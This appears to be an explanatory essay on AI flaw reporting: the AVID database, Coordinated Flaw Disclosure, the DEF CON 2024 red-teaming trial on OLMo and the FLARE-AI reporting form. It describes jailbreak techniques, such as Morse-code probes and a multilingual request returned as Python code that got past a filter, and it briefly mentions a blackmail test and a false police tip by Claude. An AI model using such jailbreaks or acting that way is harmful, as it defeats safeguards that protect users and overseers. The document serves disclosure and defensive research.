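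- a Detection is a Measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical.

These types, which have no equivalent in CVE records, suit models whose outputs vary because they let a reader see whether a record is based on one bad answer or on a measured rate.

### Gender bias in BERT

The first vulnerability in the database, AVID-2022-V001, concerns bert-base-uncased, a language model that Google published in 2018. The model predicts missing words in a sentence, and developers often adapt it for tasks such as classifying text. AVID (2022) states that the model's sentence completions show significant gender bias and perpetuate negative stereotypes about women. The entry links to two reports, both of the type "Detection".

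One report, AVID-2022-R0001, uses a test that Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy, in *HONEST*, designed to measure hurtful completions. The tester gives the model unfinished sentences about women and men, collects its *K* likeliest words for each gap, and checks them against a list of hurtful words. The score is:

number of hurtful words ÷ (number of sentences × *K*)

With 100 sentences and 20 words for each, 86 hurtful words would give a score of 0.043, or 4.3%, which is the overall rate Nozza and colleagues found in the language models they tested.

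The other report, AVID-2022-R0003, uses WinoBias, a set of sentences that mention professions. The model fills in a missing pronoun, and the tester checks whether its choices follow stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse. AVID (2022) describes the results as "significantly biased". The data format has a field for the score, but the report's web page doesn't give it, so readers can't tell from the page whether the bias was large or merely detectable.

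AVID's documentation uses V001 as its example of how the two kinds of record relate, but it lists the wrong second report, AVID-2022-R0002, which concerns a different model, xlm-roberta-base.

### How the fields compare with a CVE record

AVID's *Auxiliary Classes* describes the main fields of a record. Several have a close counterpart in CVE.

| CVE record | AVID record | Entry for V001 |
|---|---|---|
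| Supplier and product | Developer, deployer, and the dataset, model or system affected | Developer blank; deployer Hugging Face; model bert-base-uncased |
| Affected versions | No separate field | None |
| Description | Description | Gender bias in sentence completion |
| Type of weakness, from CWE | Category in a taxonomy | Group fairness |
| Public references | References | None, but the WinoBias report lists three |
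| Credit | Credit | One person from AVID and one from Hugging Face |
| Fixed version or workaround | No separate field | None |
| No counterpart | Stage of development | Evaluation |
| No counterpart | Linked reports, with metrics and the method of detection | Two Detections |

The missing version field matters little for bert-base-uncased, since anyone can download the same file and repeat the test. It matters more for a hosted model such as GPT-4o, which the supplier may change without renaming.

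The blank developer field is a more serious gap. A CVE record normally leads to a supplier who can prepare a fix, but V001 names only the site that hosts the model. AVID's *Introduction* promises "mitigation techniques if any", but the main fields have no place for a fix or the developer's reply, so a contributor could add either only as free text or a link.

### Security, ethics and performance

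AVID's *Taxonomy Library* offers two ways to classify a failure. The effect view is for auditors and sorts failures by what goes wrong. It has three domains:

- Security covers software bugs, compromised suppliers, data poisoning, theft of models and inputs that fool a model.
- Ethics covers bias, missing explanations, toxic output and misinformation.
- Performance covers accuracy, data quality and robustness, but also privacy and physical safety.

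The lifecycle view, which is for developers, has six stages borrowed from a standard process for data projects: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment. A record can have a domain, a category within that domain and a lifecycle stage.

The stage seems to show when someone noticed a problem more than where it began. V001 is filed under evaluation, although BERT presumably learned the bias from its training text, which developers choose much earlier. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces another bias report, filed under deployment. A model that rates the sentiment of text gave biased ratings to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]".

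The taxonomy is also dated. The version that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce has no separate category for prompt injection or jailbreaks, which few people had heard of when AVID wrote the taxonomy.

AVID differs from two older collections. MITRE ATLAS catalogues deliberate attacks on AI, while AVID is also meant to record unintentional failures. The AI Incident Database collects failures of deployed systems, and AVID is meant to add reproducible details about specific models and datasets.

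Many of the early entries fit this plan poorly. AVID's 40 vulnerabilities include "Uber AV Killed Pedestrian in Arizona" and "Warehouse robot ruptures can of bear spray and injures workers", which are incidents, not standing flaws. Judging by their titles, about 17 of the 40 came from the AI Incident Database and 16 from ATLAS. Only six seem to have AVID reports of their own, so AVID used its two-layer design for only a small part of the catalogue.

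Importing cases filled some gaps in CVE. For example, the method of getting malware past Cylance's detector never received a CVE ID, but AVID-2023-V004 covers it.

### The 2026 rebuild

In early 2026 AVID released a new version built around general-purpose AI. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that AI had moved from narrow systems for single decisions to assistants and agents that millions of people use. AVID now covers generative models with downloadable weights, hosted models and assistants, developer tools, and complete applications and agents.

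A spam filter or a face-recognition lock would now fall outside the scope, and BERT might too, since it fills in missing words and isn't designed to write text. AVID kept its older records as "legacy entries", with a note that it had chosen them under broader rules.

The first release of the new version added 277 reports, drawn from CVE records about AI software, automated test results, published jailbreaks, and flaws reported by companies such as the security firm Wiz. AVID also wrote connectors, programs that turn outside data into AVID records. One uses an AI agent to draft a complete report from a web page. Majumdar writes that almost all early contributors found the long submission form a burden. This connector removes that burden, but an agent can misread a page, and the announcement gives no error rate.

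AVID used to classify every record by its own taxonomy, which is now one of several options. Users can also apply CVSS scores, ATLAS techniques or their own company's categories to the same records. This is convenient for teams that already use one of these schemes, but it gives up some of the original aim of a common language. CVSS is also of little use for a record like V001, because it scores attacks and BERT's bias doesn't result from one.

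AVID's most important change has been to stop publishing new vulnerabilities. Majumdar attributes this to the lack of a broadly agreed definition of an AI vulnerability, and proposes to work on one with other organisations. Until the field agrees on a definition, AVID will record everything new as a report. It has suspended the type of record it modelled on CVE partly because of the same disagreement that has slowed CVE's own work on AI.

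### What the new reports contain

Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and only ten reports in AVID, and described its activity as "present but not continuous". *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) had already put the number of vulnerabilities at about 40. The current list is much longer, but only because reports have been added.

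| Year in the record's ID | Vulnerabilities | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13 | 5 |
| 2023 | 27 | 3 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0 | 25 |
| 2026 | 0 | 707 |
| Total | 40 | 740 |

Sorting the 707 reports from 2026 by title shows where the growth came from.

| Content | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of six models with the tool garak | 511 | 72% |
| Flaws that already had a CVE ID | 93 | 13% |
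| Individual jailbreaks and prompt injections | 66 | 9% |
| Other flaws, mostly in AI coding tools and filters | 30 | 4% |
| Bias benchmarks | 7 | 1% |

Garak is an open-source scanner that sends a model many prepared prompts, grouped into probes. One probe hides requests in Morse code, and another checks whether the model recommends Python packages that don't exist. AVID creates a separate report for each probe on each model, so a full scan of one model produced 88 reports.

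The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of the number of flaws. Readers can't tell from a title such as "gpt-oss-20b was evaluated using the probe InjectMorse" whether the model failed. AVID classifies all 511 scans as Measurements, which means that their results haven't been marked as critical by a threshold or statistical test. The database contains only five Detections, all from 2022.

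The 93 reports on existing CVE records make AI-related flaws easier to find by listing them in one place, but they add few new ones. All three examples that Majumdar uses to illustrate the new scope already had CVE IDs. One is a bug in the program DB-GPT that lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, a long-known type of software flaw.

AVID includes 66 jailbreak and prompt injection reports. Under the CVE working group's early view, most of these jailbreaks would not receive a CVE ID. About 50 of the reports, including one on a tactic called "Hex Recipe Book", cover several models each, so AVID can give a single number to a method that works on products from competing suppliers.

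### Submissions, checks and use

Anyone can submit a report through AVID's web form or propose a record on GitHub. The AVID team reviews each submission and then adds it to a new or existing vulnerability, though this last step is now on hold. AVID's connectors and a few security companies seem to have supplied most of the 2026 reports. Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar had argued for automation in *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs*, saying that it helps fill the database at scale.

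Some of AVID's imported entries seem to have been checked only lightly, although AVID describes its entries as "vetted and curated". One concerns a bug in Microsoft Account, Microsoft's general sign-in service, that doesn't look like an AI failure. Two reports on the AI agent OpenClaw have different CVE IDs but the same title, so one may be mislabelled.

There is little evidence that developers respond to AVID entries. The submission steps AVID describes don't include telling the developer first, which coordinated disclosure requires, or asking for a reply. One of the two people credited for V001 worked at Hugging Face, the deployer named in the entry, but that shows only that a researcher there helped find the bias. Any supplier response to a flaw imported from CVE would have come through the earlier CVE process.

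Other tools use AVID's categories and format more than its record numbers. Garak tags its probes with AVID categories and can export its results in AVID's format. Giskard's *AVID*, an older documentation page for another testing tool, describes a similar use of the taxonomy. The security company VulnCheck carries the records themselves, and its *Vulnerability Databases* lists AVID as an index alongside CVE and the National Vulnerability Database. Security teams can therefore access the entries, but AVID's IDs lack the scanning software and patching rules that lead teams to act on CVE IDs.

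Majumdar planned a new release every one or two weeks. The newest report in the list is dated 17 March 2026, so AVID does not seem to have kept up that pace.

### When the result depends on the test

Measuring bias requires choosing the test sentences, the words to count and how large a difference must be to qualify as a flaw. The result therefore depends on both the model and the test. In HONEST, for instance, a longer list of hurtful words could raise a model's score without any change to the model.

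*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) shows how much such choices can matter. It measures bias from the probabilities a model gives to different words for the same blank. BERT-base scored 1.27 for "he" versus "she", but 2.51 for "his" versus "her". After the researchers trained the model further on gender-balanced text, the scores fell to 0.08 and 0.36. Someone would have to rerun HONEST and WinoBias to learn whether the model also improved on those tests.

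AVID records the test along with the model. A report names the dataset and metric, so others can repeat the measurement or dispute the choice of test. A vulnerability can then include reports that use different tests. HONEST counts hurtful words and WinoBias tests pronouns, so a bias that appears in both is less likely to be a quirk of one test.

AVID doesn't specify how many tests have to agree, or how to count the tests that a model passes. Suppose someone runs ten independent tests on an unbiased model, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the chance of two or more is about 9%. If two tests gave false alarms and the tester submitted only those results, the entry would look much like V001.

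Publishing every result, as AVID now does with garak's scans, reduces this problem because readers can also see which tests a model passed. But someone still has to read the scores and decide which are bad enough to count as flaws.

Majumdar and Raj argue in *AVID Announces the Inspect AI connector, contributes Bias Benchmarks* that combining evidence across many models and uses will help people make better decisions about bias. They added two benchmarks to a public collection of tests. BBQ contains questions that lack the information needed for an answer and tests whether the model relies on stereotypes about age, religion or seven other characteristics. BOLD compares the tone of a model's text about different groups.

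So far there is little combined evidence. The 2026 reports give BBQ results for six models and BOLD results for only one of those, Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct. That model has results from two bias tests, as BERT had in 2022, but AVID has not combined them into a vulnerability record.

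## Flaw-report proposals and how they have been tried

AVID has stopped publishing new vulnerabilities until the field agrees on what an AI vulnerability is. Other researchers have tried to avoid that disagreement by collecting reports of "flaws", which can include bias and false answers as well as attacks. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed one such scheme, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. It compares each model with its developer's description of it, so the same behaviour can be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another.

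### Comparing a model with its documentation

Many developers publish model cards, which describe what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it falls short. Cattell and colleagues want these cards to cover the whole system, including any filters around the model, and to state the system's intent and scope precisely enough for outsiders to test.

The intent is a mission statement and, where possible, numerical targets. In one example, the maker of a malware detector states that the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files and misses 10% of malicious ones, for each customer with more than 100 devices. The scope mainly lists known problems that the developer has no plan or ability to fix within a year. The developer of a bare language model could use the scope to rule out reports of prompt injection. If a company then adds a hate-speech filter to that model and says the filter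 works, hate speech that reaches a user becomes a reportable flaw in the company's system.

A reporter submits one or more inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced, and an argument that those outputs violate the card. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim and then whether the behaviour conflicts with the card. It can reject a report on statistical grounds, for example because the reporter selected a few unrepresentative answers. The reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential developer data that the reporter is not allowed to see. Accepted reports would go into a catalogue called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE.

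Software would rerun the samples when a report arrives and again at intervals, since a flaw that disappears in one version of a model can return in the next. Cattell and colleagues also expect developers to add the samples to their training and test data, which could make the reruns misleading, as the blackmail test was for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A panel would need some new samples to tell whether a developer had fixed the flaw or only the reported examples.

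### Narrow promises

One objection is that developers can avoid flaw reports by promising very little. For example, people can report a refusal rate below 95% on hateful requests as a flaw only if the company has claimed at least that rate. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the model card for one Mistral model was too sparse for their process, although they consider this reasonable for a model that other developers are meant to adapt.

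Their main answer is a "common use" clause. A use that passes some threshold, such as a percentage of users, becomes part of the model's scope even if the developer never intended it. If a company describes its chatbot as entertainment but a fifth of its users ask about their medicines, incorrect doses in its answers would become reportable. Until the company updates the card, the panel could take up such a report as a special case, weigh the harm and recommend a mitigation or public disclosure.

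Cattell and colleagues don't set the clause's threshold for common use, and usually only the developer knows how people use a hosted model. They initially leave each company to identify common uses, but hope an independent body will eventually keep a shared list. A threshold based on popularity could also miss dangerous uses. If only 0.1% of a chatbot's 100 million users ask about doses, that is still 100,000 people. Cattell and colleagues also don't explain how the panel would compel a company to follow its recommendations.

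Narrow promises can lose a company sales, because a hospital may not buy a model whose card rules out medical use. This discourages narrow promises only if buyers read the card and the company's advertising doesn't contradict it. Counting breaches of unwritten policies as flaws, as FLARE-AI does, would make evasion harder. The objection still seems largely right about companies that do not want reports, so the scheme is better suited to checking the claims of companies willing to make some.

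### A common form for reports

In 2025, 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields published a proposal that focuses more on how reports reach the people who need them. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarise it in the blog post *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They want researchers to use a standard form that lists the system, the time of the test, the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policy it violates, and tags to help recipients decide what to handle first. For flaws in a model's output, they also recommend stating how often the bad output appears.

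In the invented example below, Shelfmate is a chat assistant on a public library's website, built on a language model called Quill 3. Its card contains a promise that at most 1% of its answers will recommend a book that does not exist. The entries on access, effects and disclosure follow the more detailed FLARE-AI form.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Name withheld; contact address supplied |
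| System | Shelfmate 2.1, built on Quill 3 |
| Access | The library's public website |
| Time of test | 4 May 2026, 10:00 to 12:30 |
| Description | Recommends novels that do not exist when asked for stories set in lighthouses |
| Steps to reproduce | Open a new chat, send one of the 20 attached requests, and look up the titles |
| Policy violated | The 1% limit in the system card |
| Frequency | 36 of 200 answers (20 requests, ten tries each); 2 of 200 for other subjects |
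| Effects | Readers waste time looking for the books |
| Tags | False information; Quill 3; libraries |
| Public disclosure | None so far; planned after 60 days |

The failure rate for lighthouse stories is 18%. At the promised rate, 200 answers would contain only about two invented titles. If all the attempts were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 13% and 24%, but the uncertainty is larger because the reporter used only 20 different requests.

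Shelfmate's maker could still dispute the violation. If one request in 1,000 is about lighthouses, these errors add only 0.018 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which could easily stay below 1%. The maker would have to specify in the card whether the limit applies to every subject or only to the average. Similarly, the maker of a malware detector is easier to hold to account if it promises error rates for each large customer rather than for all customers together.

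The flaw has no security impact, so under the CVE rules it should not receive an ID. But the form is also useful to people other than Shelfmate's maker. The developer of Quill 3 could check whether the model invents books in other products, and other libraries could search for the tag.

### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers may break a company's rules just by looking for flaws. Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Using a program to send the 400 questions in the Shelfmate test could break such terms. Longpre and Appel ask developers to offer a safe harbour, a commitment not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that the researchers broke the company's published rules for testing. The 2025 proposal includes legal wording that companies can adopt.

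Longpre and Appel want to extend the promise that CISA recommends for ordinary security research to research on safety and trustworthiness. They also want a reporting channel that lets researchers stay anonymous and still discuss the repair with the developer. Many companies provide only an email address. Piao and colleagues found that few disclosure policies mention safety or trustworthiness problems.

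A company that promises not to sue researchers gives up only its own legal claims. Its promise does not bind prosecutors or another company whose model it uses, and would not necessarily stop it from closing a researcher's account. Some evidence is also illegal to hold. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a researcher who saves one to prove the flaw may commit a crime, whatever the developer has promised.

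Legislation could offer wider protection. Longpre and colleagues note that US copyright rules already contain limited exemptions for research on protected systems. New AI laws do not seem to add much. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten state bills that regulate developers of advanced AI and found that none contains a safe harbour for security research done with AI's help (*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, 2026). Such research differs from testing an AI model for flaws, though the same person may do both.

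### Flaws that several companies share

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable and propose a Disclosure Coordination Center to handle them. The centre would receive each report and pass it to everyone who might need to act, including training data suppliers, model developers, hosting sites and companies that build applications on the model. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay, which the centre could extend if a developer needed more time.

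Recipients could subscribe to tags. In an example from *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Meta would subscribe to reports on its model Llama 3.3, and government agencies would subscribe to reports of effects on cybersecurity. Nobody would then need a complete list of products that contain a model, which would be hard to compile because companies often don't say whose model they use.

Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking a report before the agreed date, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with ten recipients (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 45% with 30. A leak hardly matters if the report is about a model inventing book titles. But for a jailbreak that gives access to dangerous knowledge, the centre might have to first tell only the few developers who can respond quickly, leaving the others exposed for longer.

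Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, distinguishes security vulnerabilities from "behavioral flaws" in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance warning of security vulnerabilities, which include the most severe jailbreaks, but classes most of the problems it finds in models as behavioral flaws. To be a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible, clearly undesirable and dangerous in the near term, and have a feasible technical fix. The last condition is stricter than the CVE rules, and universal jailbreaks may not meet it because developers so far have mitigations for them but no complete fix.

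### The trial at DEF CON

In August 2024, the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas hosted a trial of Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people prepared 200 reports over two days. They tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model that checks requests and answers for harmful content. Staff from the institute and from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, acted as the vendor and judged the reports.

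The event's documentation made deliberately unrealistic claims and presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model. Reporters had to show that a problem was important and conflicted with the documentation, and give evidence for it. A successful report led to a change in the model card. In AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, a guide on the organisers' website, the vendor's judges told participants that this change would earn them a bounty. Reporters could be paid even if nobody had repaired the model.

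Some of the card's claims were statistical. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* (Shea-Blymyer, 2024), an account by a researcher who took part, gives the example that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad answer is consistent with that claim. A model that refused exactly 95% of such questions would answer four or more out of 20 only about 1.6% of the time, so four bad answers would be fairly strong evidence against the claim. Smaller shortfalls take more questions to detect. If a model refused only 90%, a tester would need roughly 150 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate was below 95%.

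These calculations assume a fair sample of toxic questions, but hackers look for unusual wordings that get past the filter. Their success therefore does not necessarily contradict a claim about average behaviour. The trial's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts. But the judges could not tell from these records how often ordinary users would send similar prompts.

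### How the judges paid for evidence

Many participants began by submitting single jailbreaks, as they would at any hacking contest. The judges returned most submissions as insignificant at the first stage of review, most often because a report demonstrated a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic. To keep participants engaged, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a broader flaw. Participants could produce jailbreaks in large numbers, so the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day.

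One security engineer was frustrated by both decisions but later won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. The engineer earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of the $7,400 that McGregor and colleagues say the judges paid out of a $10,000 fund. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments. *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a DEF CON Franklin report by the conference and the University of Chicago, gives a slightly higher total of $7,850, shared by 48 people, or about one in ten participants.

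Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single submission by reporting a flaw that needed no jailbreak. When asked to summarise Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill", which does not exist, OLMo described its contents and supplied a bill number. Shea-Blymyer submitted eight such prompts with statistics on how often each worked. The judges asked for 20, so Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more about other imaginary legal documents. The report showed that OLMo was unsuitable for a type of work.

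The judges responded by changing the model card to say that OLMo was not a substitute for qualified professionals, but OLMo could still invent laws. McGregor and colleagues expect the warning to prevent much of the harm among responsible users, which is plausible for lawyers who read model cards. But the narrow-scope objection also applies here, because a valid report led the vendor to promise less. A similar report about the revised card would be weaker, even if OLMo gave the same answers.

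McGregor and colleagues call this approach denylisting, in which a developer allows every use until someone shows it is unsafe. Under allowlisting, the developer would name the uses it has tested and treat all others as unsupported. That would give customers clearer information, but few makers of general-purpose chatbots would want to advertise such a short list. McGregor and colleagues favour combining the two approaches.

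### What went wrong

The organisers had planned the event in three months and had to connect four separate pieces of software. They connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than the vendor's staff expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo to refuse when it could have sent a fixed refusal. Participants did not know this, so many of their reports described a weakness in the event's setup. The same two models might have done better in another product.

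The judges also struggled to decide which answers were harmful. For some answers, this depended on what the user meant to do with the information, and for others on local law or culture. Shea-Blymyer's first bounty came from a jailbreak that put the request in Japanese, asked for the answer in the form of a Python program and then asked for it in Korean. On the second day the organisers accepted only English, because the judges had trouble assessing other languages. This made judging manageable but excluded the use of other languages, a known way to get around filters.

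Participants had no tool for marking which of their outputs were unsafe, and the automatic scoring programs confused people more than they helped. In several reports, the written argument did not match the data. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes a team of judges who worked without a break through the weekend to assess every report by hand.

Cattell, who led the group that ran the event, concluded that the documentation was the larger problem. In an essay for DEF CON Franklin, Cattell wrote that outsiders cannot properly test a model when descriptions of what it should do are scattered and the published tests leave out much of its intended use. Cattell still favoured disclosure programmes and thought participants' tests for some security topics were better than the existing ones.

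The trial was a weak test of the independent panel because the vendor's representatives made the first decision and the event's organisers heard appeals. The vendor had also invited the criticism, and everyone worked in the same room, with volunteers helping participants improve their reports. A company that receives a damaging report from a stranger has more to lose and less reason to be patient.

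### FLARE-AI and the existing forms

The next step, FLARE-AI, was meant to make reporting easier outside an organised event. Several people who worked on the 2025 proposal and the DEF CON trial helped develop it. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations.

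| System | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Whose systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bug bounty | 4 | 7 | No | OpenAI's |
| Anthropic's disclosure form | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Anthropic's |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | Any |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | Any |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Any |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Any |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Any |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Any |

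Longer forms did not always ask for the most useful information. Developers said they need to know the version of a model and how the reporter accessed it, because the same model may behave differently on a website and inside a programming tool. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left these details to a free-text box. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, although recipients said this was essential for deciding which reports to handle first.

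Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academic researchers and nine worked for AI developers, and most of the organisations were in North America or Europe. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted detail. The team therefore required only six fields and made the rest optional or dependent on earlier answers. Researchers also pointed out that a flaw can be minor for each user but serious for society, for example when a chatbot slightly misleads millions of people, so the form has separate questions about severity for individuals and for society.

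The form opens with three yes-or-no questions. One asks whether the report involves sexual abuse material of children. If it does, FLARE-AI refuses the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, which avoids collecting illegal evidence. The other two ask whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw. Together they sort reports into four types:

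| | Someone could misuse it | No misuse expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has happened** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No harm so far** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The sorting is quick, but it relies on the reporter's judgement. One reporter could file Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police as a hazard, and another could file it as a vulnerability. The misuse question is only about what could happen, so cautious reporters may answer yes to nearly everything.

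A sample report in the paper has a similar problem. It describes how researchers recovered part of the weights of OpenAI models by sending carefully chosen requests. The report says real-world harm has occurred, although the researchers discovered the method through testing and the report names no victim. It lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but its description says the researchers extracted weights from two other models, ada and babbage. It also rates the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon", which is much less informative than a failure rate. The form has fields for statistics, but they are optional.

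### Sending one report to many recipients

FLARE-AI produces each report in a format that other software can read. Someone reporting the Shelfmate flaw could download the file or send it to recipients chosen from a list of developers, government agencies and databases. The system suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw. It can also convert the report for CERT/CC or AVID, so the reporter does not have to describe the same lighthouse stories on several forms.

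FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports by default, so attackers have less to steal. The reporter decides who receives each report, which protects the reporter's independence but leaves the timing of disclosure to someone who may never have handled an embargo. A coordination centre of the kind Longpre and Appel propose would take responsibility for that timing, whereas FLARE-AI mainly delivers the reports.

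When the paper came out in 2026, nobody had measured whether FLARE-AI led to more reports, faster sorting or more repairs. The evidence came from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. They identified confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. These sessions could show that the form was usable, but not that it would lead to more reports, because the participants already knew what a flaw was and had agreed to report one.

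There is little sign of wide use since then. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the public website as a demonstration of the reporting process. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* presents FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as possible parts of a reporting system that the US government wants to strengthen, partly through a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. There seem to be no figures on how many reports people have sent or what developers did with them.

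### The cost of a broad scope

Accepting every kind of flaw means reporters don't have to work out whether theirs is a security problem. It also covers harms that CVE leaves out, such as made-up laws and biased answers. But someone has to read all the reports. At DEF CON, 200 reports kept a team of experts busy for two days, even though the team sent most of them back at the first stage of review.

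Suppose a developer receives 10,000 reports a month and 1% of them describe a lasting flaw. If a first reading takes five minutes per report, reading them all takes about 830 hours, or the work of roughly five full-time employees. If the readers recognise 90% of the good reports and accept 5% of the others, they will pass 90 good reports and 495 bad ones to specialists. About 15% of the reports that reach the specialists would describe a real flaw, and the specialists would still have to measure a failure rate for each.

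Sending a report to several recipients could multiply the work of reading it. If a reporter uses FLARE-AI to send the same file to five developers, the reporter avoids filling in four more forms, but the file is read five times instead of once. A coordination centre could read the report once, combine it with duplicates and forward the result. Avoiding repeated reading seems a stronger argument for a centre than convenience for reporters, although someone would have to pay the centre's staff.

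Like GitHub, Apple has trouble with the volume of reports. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) describes a real flaw in Apple's Mac software that was overlooked among false reports. Researchers at the security company Bynario said Apple's new bounty rules had delayed their reports of dozens of vulnerabilities. Flaw reports that claim a failure rate would take even longer to check.

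McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system that gives more attention to people who have sent good reports. This conflicts with anonymous reporting, which protects employees and others who fear retaliation. A recipient could give known reporters priority and ask anonymous ones for samples that software can rerun, as Cattell and colleagues suggest. For Shelfmate, a program could resend the 20 requests and check the titles against the catalogue. It could not so easily decide whether a joke was racist or advice to a patient was dangerous, so those reports would still need an expert.
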